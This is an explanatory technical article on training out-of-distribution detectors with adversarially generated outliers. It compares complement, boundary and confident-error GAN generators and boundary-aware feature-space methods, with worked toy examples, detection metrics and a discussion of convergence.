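# Training detectors on adversarially generated out-of-distribution inputs: methods, failures and effects on explanations

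## Out-of-distribution inputs, detectors and the two-network game

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input to a machine-learning model comes from a different source than the model's training data, while an in-distribution input comes from the same source. Most classifiers cannot tell the two apart. A network trained only on images of cats, dogs and horses will classify a photograph of a bridge as one of those three animals, often with high probability. Such models are built on the assumption that every test input will come from the same distribution as the training data. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) call this the closed-set assumption in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

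The usual remedy is a detector, a model or formula that scores each input and rejects it if the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. The textbook chapter *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) treats this as a two-way classification task and adds that the training set defines what is out of distribution. But the training set contains only familiar examples. Unfamiliar ones are scarce and would have to cover an enormous space. Some researchers create the missing examples with another model, called a generator, and train it together with the detector so that an improvement in either makes the other's task harder.

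### What counts as unfamiliar

We can define "unfamiliar" precisely using the training source's probability density $p(x)$, which is high where the source yields many inputs and low where it yields few. The standard rule picks a threshold $\lambda$ so that the region where $p(x) > \lambda$ holds most of the source's probability, say 95%, and counts everything outside that region as an outlier. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) sets out this rule in order to argue against it.

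Their objection survives even a perfect knowledge of $p$. Infinitely many regions hold 95% of the probability, and the density rule selects one of them only after somebody has chosen how to write the inputs down. If an invertible function $f$ re-encodes the data, the density changes by the amount that $f$ stretches or squeezes the space:

$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = p_X(x)\,\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|^{-1}$$

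A density threshold is a usable working rule for detecting out-of-distribution inputs, but it depends on a choice of representation (pixels, or some network's internal features) that the data do not determine. For example, if a source yields numbers between 0 and 1 with density $2x$, values near 0 are rare. Recording the square, $z = x^2$, loses no information, because taking the root recovers $x$. But the density of $z$ is $2x$ divided by the derivative $2x$, which is 1 everywhere, so values near 0 no longer have a lower density than the rest. Le Lan and Dinh show that, under weak assumptions, a suitable re-encoding flattens any density in this way.

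Four cases show where the definitions part ways. Suppose the training photographs of cats, dogs and horses all come from clear days.

Density models can fail to detect out-of-distribution images, even random noise, whose true density under the distribution of photographs is practically zero. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) fitted a density model to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes. The model separated Gaussian noise from the photographs perfectly, but it did slightly worse than chance on noise made from two extreme pixel values. It also gave photographs of house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10's own images.

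A fox belongs to an animal class that was absent from training, so none of the three available labels is right. It may look much like a dog, though, so its image doesn't necessarily have low probability density under the training distribution. Researchers call the appearance of a new class a semantic shift, and *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the main target of the field.

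Photographs of dogs in a snowstorm can illustrate covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the rule that labels them does not. The snowy photographs come from a new source, so they are OOD by the definition above, yet most users would want the classifier to answer "dog". Yang and colleagues therefore offer another definition of OOD inputs, as those to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". A pet-photo application should still recognize the dog in the snow, while a classifier of medical scans might do better to refuse any image from an unfamiliar scanner. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats covariate and semantic shift as separate axes and argues that detecting covariate shift is useful in its own right, for instance at night, when the objects are familiar but accuracy is likely to fall.

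The slightly altered training image is the odd one out. If someone adds a change $\delta$ to a dog photograph $x$, too small to notice, and the classifier's answer flips, the result is an adversarial example. Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Data*, give the usual formal condition for a classifier $f$:

$$x' = x + \delta, \qquad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon, \qquad f(x') \ne f(x)$$

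Whether an altered image is an adversarial example depends on a particular classifier's output, not on where the image came from. A random change as large as the attacker's does not produce an adversarial example if it leaves the output unchanged. Surveys still classify adversarial examples under covariate shift, and strictly speaking the altered image does come from a new source, the attacker. An input can also be both out-of-distribution and adversarial, as when an attacker alters the fox photograph until a detector accepts it.

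Anomaly detection and open-set recognition are often confused with OOD detection. Anomaly detection treats all normal data as a single group and looks for departures of either kind, such as a scratched part on an assembly line. According to Salehi and colleagues, its training set may itself contain a few anomalies. Open-set recognition asks a classifier to label its known classes correctly while flagging inputs from classes it never saw. This is nearly the same task as detecting semantic shift, and *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) attributes the difference mostly to how researchers build the benchmarks. Open-set benchmarks hold back some classes of a single dataset, whereas OOD benchmarks bring in other datasets. According to Yang and colleagues, open-set work also discourages extra training data, which rules out training on collected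 outliers.

### Confidence as a detector

The cheapest detector reuses the classifier. For each of $K$ classes the network computes a raw score, or logit, $z_k$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$f_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The largest of these probabilities is the classifier's confidence. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed accepting an input when this confidence exceeds a threshold and rejecting it otherwise.

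A classifier's confidence, taken at face value, is a poor guide to whether an input resembles its training data. One classifier of handwritten digits gave random Gaussian noise an average confidence of 91%. Part of the reason is the exponential in the softmax. With ten classes, a logit that leads each of the other nine by 2 yields a confidence of 45%, and a lead of 5 yields 94%, so a modest change in the logits can produce near-certainty. The probabilities must also sum to one over the known classes, so the classifier can't assign any to "none of these". Ordinary training measures the loss only at training examples, so nothing in it pushes confidence down on other inputs. Yang and colleagues report a further cause in networks that rescale their internal signals using averages from the training data. Those averages don't fit unfamiliar inputs, which can lead to abnormally large activations.

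The method still often works because genuine inputs tend to receive even higher confidence, and the threshold only requires a difference in rank. With the same digit classifier, a genuine digit received higher confidence than a noise image about 90% of the time. The difference can be much smaller, though. When Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a part-of-speech tagger on newspaper text and tested it on weblogs, newspaper text received higher confidence than weblog text 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

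Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the approach is fundamentally mistaken because it conflates uncertainty about the label with unfamiliarity. A blurred photograph that could show a cat or a dog is in-distribution but gets low confidence. A fox that resembles a dog in every feature the network uses is out-of-distribution but gets high confidence, so no confidence threshold classifies both images correctly.

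### How to score a detector

Papers on out-of-distribution detection often report two metrics. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a detector ranks a random in-distribution input above a random outlier, with ties counting half. Random guessing scores 50% and perfect ranking scores 100%. The true negative rate at 95% true positive rate is the share of outliers the detector rejects when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs, which count as the positives.

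Take ten inputs with these confidences:

| Source | Confidence |
|---|---|
| In-distribution | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.60 |
| Outliers | 0.95, 0.80, 0.70, 0.55, 0.40 |

There are 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of one in-distribution input and one outlier. The top four in-distribution inputs each score higher than all five outliers, which accounts for 20 pairs. The last, at 0.60, scores higher than only the outliers at 0.55 and 0.40, which adds 2 more. The AUROC is therefore 22/25, or 88%.

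The other measure is the true negative rate when at least 95% of in-distribution inputs pass. Four of the five would be only 80%, so all five must pass. This requires lowering the threshold to 0.60, where the detector rejects two of the five outliers, a true negative rate of 40%. If 80% had been enough, the threshold could have been 0.96 and the detector would have rejected every outlier. The whole difference comes from one in-distribution photograph with a low score, which is why a detector can have a respectable AUROC but a poor true negative rate.

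Papers differ in which class they treat as positive. *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2017) uses the convention above. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich reverse it. They require the detector to catch 95% of outliers and report the share of in-distribution inputs that raise a false alarm. In the example, catching all five outliers means flagging everything at or below 0.95, which wrongly flags one in-distribution input, a false positive rate of 20%. Subtracting that from 100% gives 80%, not the 40% above, so figures from one convention cannot be converted to the other. The AUROC is the same under both.

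Neither number reflects how rare outliers are. If 100 of 100,000 inputs are outliers, a threshold that passes 95% of genuine inputs produces 4,995 false alarms and at most 100 true ones.

### Outlier exposure

If ordinary training never lowers confidence away from the data, the obvious repair is to add training examples from elsewhere and lower it there. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich named this outlier exposure. For a classifier they minimise

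$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{in}}\left[-\log f_y(x)\right] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \text{out}}\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log f_k(x')\right]$$

The left-hand term is the usual classification loss. The right-hand term averages over a fixed collection of outliers and is smallest when the network assigns probability $1/K$ to each class. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms and is 0.5 in their image experiments.

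For CIFAR-10, the training outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a huge collection of small images scraped from the web, with those that also appear in CIFAR removed. The test outliers were of other kinds. The false positive rate with 95% of outliers caught fell from 34.9% to 9.5%, and the AUROC rose from 89.3% to 97.8%. Li and colleagues argue that outlier exposure does not remove the confusion between uncertainty and unfamiliarity. They may well be right in principle, but gains this large on outliers absent from training are hard to dismiss.

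Someone has to choose the training outliers, and the results depend on that choice. Lee and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with the same objective, up to a constant, and used SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, as the outliers. The true negative rate rose from 13.7% to 99.8% on SVHN, but fell from 13.6% to 9.9% on TinyImageNet, a set of everyday photographs that the classifier had not seen. With the roles swapped, a house-number classifier trained on CIFAR-10 outliers rejected practically every kind of outlier in the tests. Lee and colleagues attributed the failure on TinyImageNet to poor coverage, meaning that the training outliers reached too small a share of the relevant OOD region, because house numbers cover very little of what lies around photographs of animals and vehicles.

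Other choices of training outliers have different problems. When Hendrycks and colleagues used training images with added noise as outliers, the classifier memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting other outliers. Using CIFAR-10 images as outliers hardly helped a CIFAR-100 classifier. In text, when outliers differed from the training data in superficial formatting, the network could satisfy the training objective by relying on that difference and remain a weak detector. Favouring difficult outliers improved detection of the hardest anomalies but slightly worsened detection of plain noise.

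### Two networks, or a network and a search

A generator could take over the choosing. The model for this is the generative adversarial network (GAN), which dates from 2014 and had a different purpose, the production of realistic data. It consists of a generator $G$, which turns random numbers $z$ into an output $G(z)$, and a discriminator $D$, which assigns each input a probability of being real. Their shared objective is

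$$\min_G \max_D \;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{in}}\left[\log D(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log\left(1 - D(G(z))\right)\right]$$

The expression is high when $D$ outputs values near 1 on real data and near 0 on generated data. The two terms add up to −0.21 if $D$ outputs 0.9 on a real image and 0.1 on a generated one, but to −1.39 if it outputs 0.5 on both. Training alternates between adjusting $D$ to raise the total and adjusting $G$ to lower it. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on GANs describes this as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain equals the other's loss.

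The ideal game reaches equilibrium when the generated data match the real data and the discriminator outputs one half everywhere. Real networks are not guaranteed to get there. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the objective is nonconvex in the generator's parameters and nonconcave in the discriminator's, so the classical convergence guarantees don't apply and practitioners rely on alternating gradient steps and various stabilising tricks. A common failure is mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of output.

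Adversarial training has the same nested shape with no second network. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{in}}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the classifier's parameters, $L$ for its loss and $S$ for the set of permitted changes, typically a small limit on how far any pixel may move. The maximisation is an inner search for the worst input near each example. Mądry and colleagues carry it out by projected gradient descent: change the image a little in the direction that raises the loss, pull it back inside $S$ if it has strayed, and repeat. The minimisation then trains the classifier on whatever the search found. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their networks kept an accuracy of 89% on handwritten digits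 and 46% on CIFAR-10.

If the loss is small for every change in $S$, no permitted attack can succeed, but the search may miss the worst case. Empirical evidence suggests it seldom does, since searches from 100,000 random starting points around a single image ended at very similar losses. The method gives no guarantee for changes outside $S$.

The inner search starts from a given example and must stay close to it, while a GAN's generator starts from random numbers and has no built-in limit. The desired answers also differ, since a classifier should still label an imperceptibly altered picture of a dog "dog" but should not label an outlier confidently. Later work, however, also runs the inner search on outliers.

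A GAN can serve as a source of outliers if its generator's output replaces the fixed dataset used in outlier exposure. This requires writing an objective for the generator instead of choosing a dataset. The standard GAN objective is unsuitable without changes because it rewards similarity to the training data. Rewarding distance from that data instead can lead the generator to produce noise, which many detectors already reject. This leaves the question of what the objective should reward.

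## Three answers to what the generator should produce

Three papers from 2017 and 2018 differ on what the generator should produce. In one, its samples fill the space around and between the classes. In another, they lie at the edge of the data, and in the third, they are inputs on which the classifier is confidently wrong. A toy problem with two classes in the plane helps show where each generator's samples would fall.

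The two classes are round Gaussian clouds with a standard deviation of 1, the left centred at (−3, 0) and the right at (3, 0). A disc of radius 2 around each centre contains 86% of that class, and the discs are 2 units apart. If the classes are equally common, the ideal classifier's logit for the right class exceeds its logit for the left by six times the horizontal coordinate. It therefore gives each class a probability of 0.5 everywhere on the vertical midline, even at (0, 100), and gives the right class a probability of 0.9 only 0.37 units to the right of that line. At (30, 0), where there is almost no data from either class, it gives the right class a probability of almost 1.

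Two of the three methods measure confidence on a generated input with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far one probability distribution lies from another. Here it compares the uniform distribution $U$ with the classifier's output $f(x)$:

$$KL(U \,\|\, f(x)) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log\frac{1/K}{f_k(x)}$$

This penalty is the earlier outlier-exposure term minus the constant $\log K$. It is 0 for the output (0.5, 0.5). For (0.9, 0.1) it is ½ log(0.5/0.9) + ½ log(0.5/0.1), or −0.29 + 0.80, about 0.51. At the point (30, 0), the ideal classifier's penalty is about 89.

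### The complement generator

*Good Semi-supervised Learning That Requires a Bad GAN* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2017) addresses a different problem, semi-supervised learning, in which a classifier trains on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Earlier work had added a GAN to this by giving the discriminator $K+1$ classes, the $K$ real ones plus a reject class for generated inputs. This worked well, but generators that produced better images tended to result in worse classifiers. Dai and colleagues concluded that the generator should produce inputs that lie around the real data but not among them.

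The definition uses the network's internal features. Let $h$ be the feature vector of an input and $w_k \cdot h$ the logit of class $k$, with the logit of the reject class fixed at 0. For each class, let $F_k$ be the region of feature space where that class's density exceeds some threshold. Now enclose all these regions in a bounded convex set $\mathcal{B}$, meaning one that contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. A complement generator is one whose outputs fill exactly

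$$F_G = \mathcal{B} \setminus \bigcup_{k=1}^{K} F_k$$

In the toy problem, suppose the network's only feature is the horizontal coordinate $u$, plus a constant to allow an offset in the logits. The left class then occupies roughly −5 to −1 and the right class 1 to 5. With $\mathcal{B}$ running from −5 to 5, the complement generator has to fill the gap between −1 and 1. Logits of $-u-1$ for the left class and $u-1$ for the right would separate the classes and reject inputs in the gap. At $u=-3$ they are 2 and −4, so the network predicts "left". At $u=0$ both are −1, below the reject class's logit of 0, so the network rejects the input.

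Dai and colleagues prove that a complement generator forces the class boundaries out of the dense regions. They assume that each dense region contains at least one labelled example and that the regions are separate, so any line segment between two of them passes through a point outside both. They also assume that the discriminator has converged, meaning it classifies every labelled example correctly, gives every real example at least one positive class logit, and gives every generated example only negative class logits.

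The proof first extends that last condition from the generated examples to all of $F_G$. If every weight vector has length at most $C$, and every point of $F_G$ lies within distance $r$ of a generated example, then every class logit in $F_G$ is less than $Cr$. As the examples get denser, $r$ goes to zero, so in the limit no class logit is positive anywhere in $F_G$.

Now suppose the network labels some point $a$ in the left class's dense region as "right". The "right" logit is the largest one there, and at least one class logit is positive, so the "right" logit must be positive at $a$. It is also positive at $b$, a labelled example of the right class. The segment from $a$ to $b$ stays inside $\mathcal{B}$, because $\mathcal{B}$ is convex, and somewhere it crosses the gap, at a point $g = \alpha a + (1-\alpha) b$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Logits are linear in the features, so

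$$w_{\text{right}} \cdot g = \alpha\,(w_{\text{right}} \cdot a) + (1-\alpha)\,(w_{\text{right}} \cdot b) > 0$$

For example, if the logits are 2 at $a$ and 3 at $b$, the logit halfway between them is 2.5. But $g$ lies in $F_G$, where no class logit is positive. The supposition was therefore false, so every point in a dense region gets its own class's label, and the boundaries can only run where data are sparse.

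The theorem would fail without the bounding set $\mathcal{B}$. The class logits are linear in the features, so the points where all of them are negative form a convex set. The space outside two separate regions is not convex, because a segment joining points on opposite sides of a region passes through it. If the generator had to fill all of that space, no discriminator could meet the assumptions. With a bound, a discriminator can meet them, but the network has to learn features that push the classes out to the ends of $\mathcal{B}$, as the horizontal coordinate does. Using both raw coordinates as features would not work if $\mathcal{B}$ were an oval around the two discs. Generated points would surround the left disc, and linear logits that are negative all around a disc are also negative inside it.

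A theorem about class boundaries is also not enough for detection. In the solution above, the input (−3, 50) has the same feature value as the centre of the left class, so the network accepts it. The input (30, 0) lies outside $\mathcal{B}$ and gets a "right" logit of 29.

*How Does GAN-based Semi-supervised Learning Work?* (Liu and Xiang, 2020) raises several objections to the theory. One is that the proof tacitly assumes that each class forms a single connected region in feature space. If the left class had two separate regions and labelled examples in only one, the argument above would rule out the label "left" for the other region just as it rules out "right". Liu and Xiang instead require a labelled example in every connected region. In a test with three discs, two of which belonged to the same class, leaving one of those two without labels made its classification vary between training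 runs.

They also consider the demand that the generator fill the whole complement far too strong, since the proof uses only one generated point between $a$ and $b$. They reject the conclusion that the generator must be "bad", because in their analysis the best generator in this game is imperfect but still resembles the data. These objections seem right on a careful reading of the proof, though they weaken the explanation more than the method.

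In practice nobody can sample the complement directly, so Dai and colleagues train the generator on

$$\min_G \; -\mathcal{H}(p_G) \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_G}\!\left[\log p(x)\,\mathbb{1}[p(x)>\epsilon]\right] \;+\; \left\| \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_G} h(x) - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{unlabelled}}\, h(x)\right\|^2$$

The first term spreads the outputs out, because the entropy $\mathcal{H}(p_G)$ is higher when they are more varied. The middle term penalises outputs whose density under the data distribution, as estimated by a separate pre-trained model, exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$. The last term, called feature matching, keeps the average generated feature close to the average real one, which loosely stands in for the bound $\mathcal{B}$.

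On a two-dimensional test with four interlocking spirals, Dai and colleagues built the complement by hand, sampling points uniformly from a box and deleting those that fell on the data. The class boundaries were almost perfect and always ran through the generated points. On real images, their generator lowered the error rate compared with one trained by feature matching alone, from 6.83% to 4.25% with 1,000 labelled house numbers (SVHN) and from 16.14% to 14.41% with 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images. With 100 labelled handwritten digits (MNIST), it made 79.5 errors instead of 85.0, a difference well within the spread of about 10 between runs.

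The gains are weak evidence that low density itself helps, because the reported SVHN and CIFAR-10 models did not use the density penalty. Adding it on SVHN changed the error only from 4.25% to 4.19%, and Dai and colleagues never trained a density model for CIFAR-10 because they expected no benefit. They argue that feature matching already produced such unrealistic images on these datasets that few had high density. The gains there came mostly from the greater variety of the generator's outputs.

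### The boundary generator

Lee and colleagues designed their generator for OOD detection from the start. They replaced the fixed outliers in the confidence objective with generated ones and trained three networks together, a classifier with parameters $\theta$, a generator $G$ and a discriminator $D$:

$$\min_G \max_D \min_\theta \;\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\left[-\log f_y(x)\right]}_{\text{classification loss}} + \beta\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[KL(U \,\|\, f(G(z)))\right]}_{\text{confidence penalty}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\left[\log D(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log(1-D(G(z)))\right]}_{\text{GAN score}}$$

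The classification loss depends only on the classifier. The confidence penalty, weighted by $\beta$, is low when the classifier has low confidence on generated inputs. The classifier can reduce the penalty by lowering its confidence on those inputs, and the generator can reduce it by producing inputs on which the classifier's confidence is already low. The GAN score is the ordinary GAN objective, which the discriminator is trained to maximize and the generator to minimize.

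The algorithm repeats three updates:

1. Draw a batch of training inputs and a batch of random vectors, and adjust $D$ to raise the GAN score.
2. Draw new random vectors, and adjust $G$ to lower the GAN score plus $\beta$ times the confidence penalty.
3. Draw another batch of each, and adjust the classifier to lower the classification loss plus $\beta$ times the confidence penalty.

Lee and colleagues expected the generator to produce samples just outside the dense region of the data. The discriminator moves the samples towards the data, and the confidence penalty moves them away because, they argue, it can replace the log of the data's density. This substitution works only if the classifier already has low confidence wherever data are scarce. In the toy problem, the ideal classifier's penalty of 89 at (30, 0) would imply an extremely high density at a point where there is almost none.

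Where the boundary generator places its samples depends on the classifier. With an ordinary classifier, the penalty is zero only on the midline, and the pull of the data keeps the samples from drifting along that line, so they end up in the gap between the discs and not on the outer sides. If the classifier already outputs (0.5, 0.5) everywhere outside the discs, the penalty is zero all around them and positive inside, so the samples can form a ring around each disc.

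Lee and colleagues demonstrated the method on two Gaussian clouds much like these, and their generated points traced the clouds' outline. But they had first trained the classifier on outliers from a box surrounding the clouds. *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2019) found that without this pretraining, the generated points cover only part of the boundary.

The shared penalty is also awkward because the classifier learns nothing new from a generated input that perfectly meets the generator's confidence goal. For two classes, the penalty's slope with respect to the gap between the logits is the larger probability minus one half, which is 0.4 at (0.9, 0.1) and 0 at (0.5, 0.5). The classifier learns from inputs that miss the goal because the discriminator has pulled them into regions where the classifier is still confident.

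### Does this training have to converge?

The discriminator's update is designed to raise the objective. Lee and colleagues are therefore wrong to state that the algorithm "monotonically decreases the objective function", which is their reason for saying it is guaranteed to converge. In the earlier GAN example, a better discriminator raised the score from −1.39 to −0.21. The other two networks' parameters stay fixed during the discriminator's update, so the whole objective rises by the same 1.18.

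The argument does work for an idealised algorithm that trains the discriminator to its optimum after every change in the generator. The objective would then depend only on the generator and the classifier, and since both lower it, sufficiently small and exact steps would reduce it every time. Actual training, however, takes a single noisy step on the discriminator per round.

A two-number game shows what can happen instead. One player picks $x$ to make the product $xy$ small and the other picks $y$ to make it large. The only equilibrium is $x=y=0$. Start at (1, 0) and let the players alternate, each taking a gradient step of size 1, so that $x$ becomes $x-y$ and then $y$ becomes $y$ plus the new $x$. The pair moves through

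(1, 0) → (1, 1) → (0, 1) → (−1, 0) → (−1, −1) → (0, −1) → (1, 0)

and repeats for ever. If both players step at the same time, the pair spirals outwards, from (1, 0) to (1, 1), (0, 2), (−2, 2) and (−4, 0).

Shugart and Altschuler (2025) show in *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge* that no ordinary schedule of step sizes avoids this failure. The schedules they found that do reach the equilibrium include deliberate steps in the wrong direction, which Lee and colleagues' algorithm does not take.

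Lee and colleagues use alternating steps, which are the safer kind. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reviews a proof that alternating steps keep the parameters bounded on games like $xy$ if the steps are not too large. It also proves fast convergence near an equilibrium if the objective curves strongly upwards in the minimising player's parameters and strongly downwards in the maximising player's. Neural networks generally lack this property, though alternating updates did speed up GAN training in the paper's experiments. Joint training may well converge in practice, but the method does not guarantee it.

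### How well the boundary generator detects outliers

The main results use LSUN, a collection of scene photographs, as the outliers. With the threshold set to accept 95% of in-distribution images, a 13-layer CIFAR-10 classifier rejected 14.0% of LSUN images after ordinary training and 39.1% after joint training. For a house-number classifier, the share rejected rose from 46.3% to 98.9%. Classification accuracy rose slightly on CIFAR-10, from 80.1% to 81.4%, and stayed at 93.8% on house numbers. The CIFAR-10 classifier also rejected more TinyImageNet images, 35.0% compared with 13.6%, whereas training it on real house numbers had not helped on that dataset.

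However, the CIFAR-10 classifier's AUROC on LSUN was only 40.7% before joint training, which is worse than guessing. Joint training raised it to 75.1%. Lee and colleagues also tuned the method separately for each kind of test outlier. The generator was not trained on real outliers, but they used 1,000 images of each kind to choose among 126 combinations of penalty weight, batch size and learning rate, and they report the best test result.

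It is also unclear how much of the gain depends on generating outliers near the boundary. Lee and colleagues tried a variant that took its outliers from an ordinary GAN, trained only to imitate the data. This often helped too, but always less than the boundary generator. They also tried adding a term that Dai and colleagues had used to increase variety by pushing generated images apart. With this term, the CIFAR-10 classifier rejected more LSUN images (49.1%, up from 39.1%) but fewer images of house numbers (13.2%, down from 25.4%).

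Without tuning for each test set, most of the benefit disappears. Hendrycks and colleagues ran the published code at its default settings, with a different network and a single model for all test outliers. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose only from 88.1% to 89.6%, and the false positive rate when detecting 95% of outliers worsened from 32.3% to 37.3%. When they then fine-tuned the same network on real, varied outliers, the false positive rate fell to 11.8%. The default settings may understate how well the method can work, but anyone facing unknown outliers couldn't tune it for them either.

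Lee and colleagues' method does even worse in later comparisons. *BOOD* (Liao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists an average AUROC of 69.2% for the method with CIFAR-100 as the training data, against 76.5% for plain softmax confidence, and its classification accuracy is 9 percentage points lower. On ImageNet-100, which has larger images, the AUROC is 67.0% against 90.0%. GANs of that generation had trouble generating such images, and Hendrycks and colleagues left TinyImageNet and Places365 out of their own rerun because the GAN could not generate them stably.

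Liao and colleagues also train on inputs near a decision boundary, but their later method generates them with a diffusion model, which makes images by removing noise step by step. They find the training examples whose features lie closest to a boundary by counting the small steps needed to change the classifier's answer. They then push those features across the boundary and a few steps further, and use the diffusion model to turn the results into pictures.

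On CIFAR-100, with the threshold set to accept 95% of in-distribution images, this cut the average share of outliers accepted from 40.3%, for the best earlier method in the comparison, to 10.7%. On ImageNet-100 the improvement was much smaller, from 38.8% to 35.4%. *GOOD* (2025) likewise steers a ready-made diffusion model towards sparse regions, without training the generator.

Liao and colleagues use "boundary" to mean the line where the classifier switches from one class to another, whereas Lee and colleagues meant the edge of the data. In the toy problem, Liao and colleagues' procedure would take the points of the left cloud nearest the midline and push them slightly past it. It would put nothing on the far sides of the two discs, and its generator does not change in response to the detector.

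### The confident-error generator

Sricharan and Srivastava (2018), in *Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples*, kept Lee and colleagues' three networks and reversed the generator's goal. Their objective has the same three terms, but the generator now maximises it:

$$\min_\theta \max_G \max_D \;\; \text{classification loss} + \beta \cdot \text{confidence penalty} + \text{GAN score}$$

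This one change of sign rearranges the alliances:

| Network | Confidence penalty | GAN score |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | lowers it | no effect |
| Discriminator | no effect | raises it |
| Boundary generator | lowers it | lowers it |
| Confident-error generator | raises it | raises it |

The boundary generator is trained against the discriminator and has the same objective as the classifier on generated inputs. The confident-error generator is trained against the classifier, and it makes the discriminator's task easier because inputs that look nothing like the data are easy to recognise as generated. If the detector is the classifier's confidence, only the confident-error method trains the generator against the detector. Lee and colleagues' method trains the generator against the discriminator, which is not used for detection after training.

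In the toy problem, the confident-error generator would move away from the midline, where the penalty is 0. It would also avoid the centres of the discs, where the classifier is confident but the discriminator cannot easily tell generated points from real ones. It would instead produce points somewhere like (30, 0). Once the classifier learns to output (0.5, 0.5) there, the penalty at that spot disappears and the generator moves on, perhaps to (−30, 0) or in another direction where the classifier is still confident. Each move therefore supplies inputs that are very useful for training the classifier.

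The generator maximises the reversed divergence $KL(f(x)\,\|\,U)$, while the classifier minimises the original $KL(U\,\|\,f(x))$. Sricharan and Srivastava explain that the original gives the classifier stronger gradients. The difference is large for confident outputs. At (0.99, 0.01), the slope with respect to the gap between the logits is 0.49 for the original and about 0.05 for the reversed version. With two classes, the reversed version can never exceed log 2, about 0.69, whereas the original grows without limit as the classifier becomes more confident, and had already reached 89 at (30, 0). A generator that maximised the original could keep increasing it by producing samples ever further from the data.

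Although the GAN score has a maximum, nothing in the objective pulls the generated inputs back toward the data. The score reaches its maximum once the discriminator separates real from generated inputs perfectly, and it stays there however far the generated inputs are from the data. For images, the limited range of pixel values bounds that distance, but the space of possible inputs is still enormous.

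Sricharan and Srivastava tested both generators on handwritten characters, with pictures of clothing as the outliers. The boundary generator produced what looked like complete characters. Their own generator produced crisp but incomplete pieces of characters, which are roughly what one would want because a classifier could easily misclassify a piece as a whole character. Detection with their generator was close to that of a classifier trained on the clothing pictures. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, their generator's AUROC was about 12% higher on average than the boundary generator's across house numbers, ImageNet and LSUN.

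This supports reversing the sign, at least on small images. But the main comparison is with a method that barely beat plain softmax confidence when Hendrycks and colleagues ran it, so the result does not show that confident errors are better training material than real, varied outliers. A classifier trained on house numbers still did better on house numbers, as expected.

### Starting easy and getting harder

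The three generators so far each aim at a single kind of target, and they produce whole inputs or, in Dai and colleagues' case, inputs defined by their features. *Out-of-distribution Detection with Boundary Aware Learning* (Pei, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) combines easy outliers with ones that get harder during training, and works entirely in the feature space of an already trained classifier. It trains only a generator and a discriminator, so the classifier's accuracy cannot drop. The discriminator then becomes part of the detector.

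The easy outliers need no generator. For each batch of real features, Pei and colleagues find the smallest and largest value of every coordinate and draw points uniformly from the resulting box. This is close to a hand-built complement generator whose bounding set is a box, except that it keeps the points that land on the data. In two dimensions that would be a serious flaw, since the two discs fill 63% of the tightest box around them. In ten dimensions, two balls of the same radius would fill only about 0.2% of their tightest box. Pei and colleagues also give the uniform points a lower weight to limit the harm from those that land on the data.

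The hard outliers start from the generator, which here has the ordinary job of imitating real features. Pei and colleagues take a generated feature $h$ and shift every coordinate in the direction that lowers the discriminator's score:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial D(h)}{\partial h}\right)$$

In the toy problem, this would move an imitation of a left-class point out of the disc, or at least towards its rim. The size of the shift, $\epsilon$, is random, which adds variety. Early in training, the generator's imitations are poor, so the shifted features are easy to reject. As the imitations improve, the shifted features start closer to the real data and become harder to tell apart from it. The discriminator also trains on the easy outliers throughout.

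The discriminator also receives the class label with each feature, and it trains on real features paired with wrong labels as further negative examples. This teaches it a boundary for each class instead of a single boundary around all the data. At test time, Pei and colleagues multiply the classifier's confidence by the discriminator's score. If the classifier assigns 95% confidence to "dog" but the discriminator gives that feature and label a score of 0.2, the result is 0.19, and a sensible threshold rejects the image.

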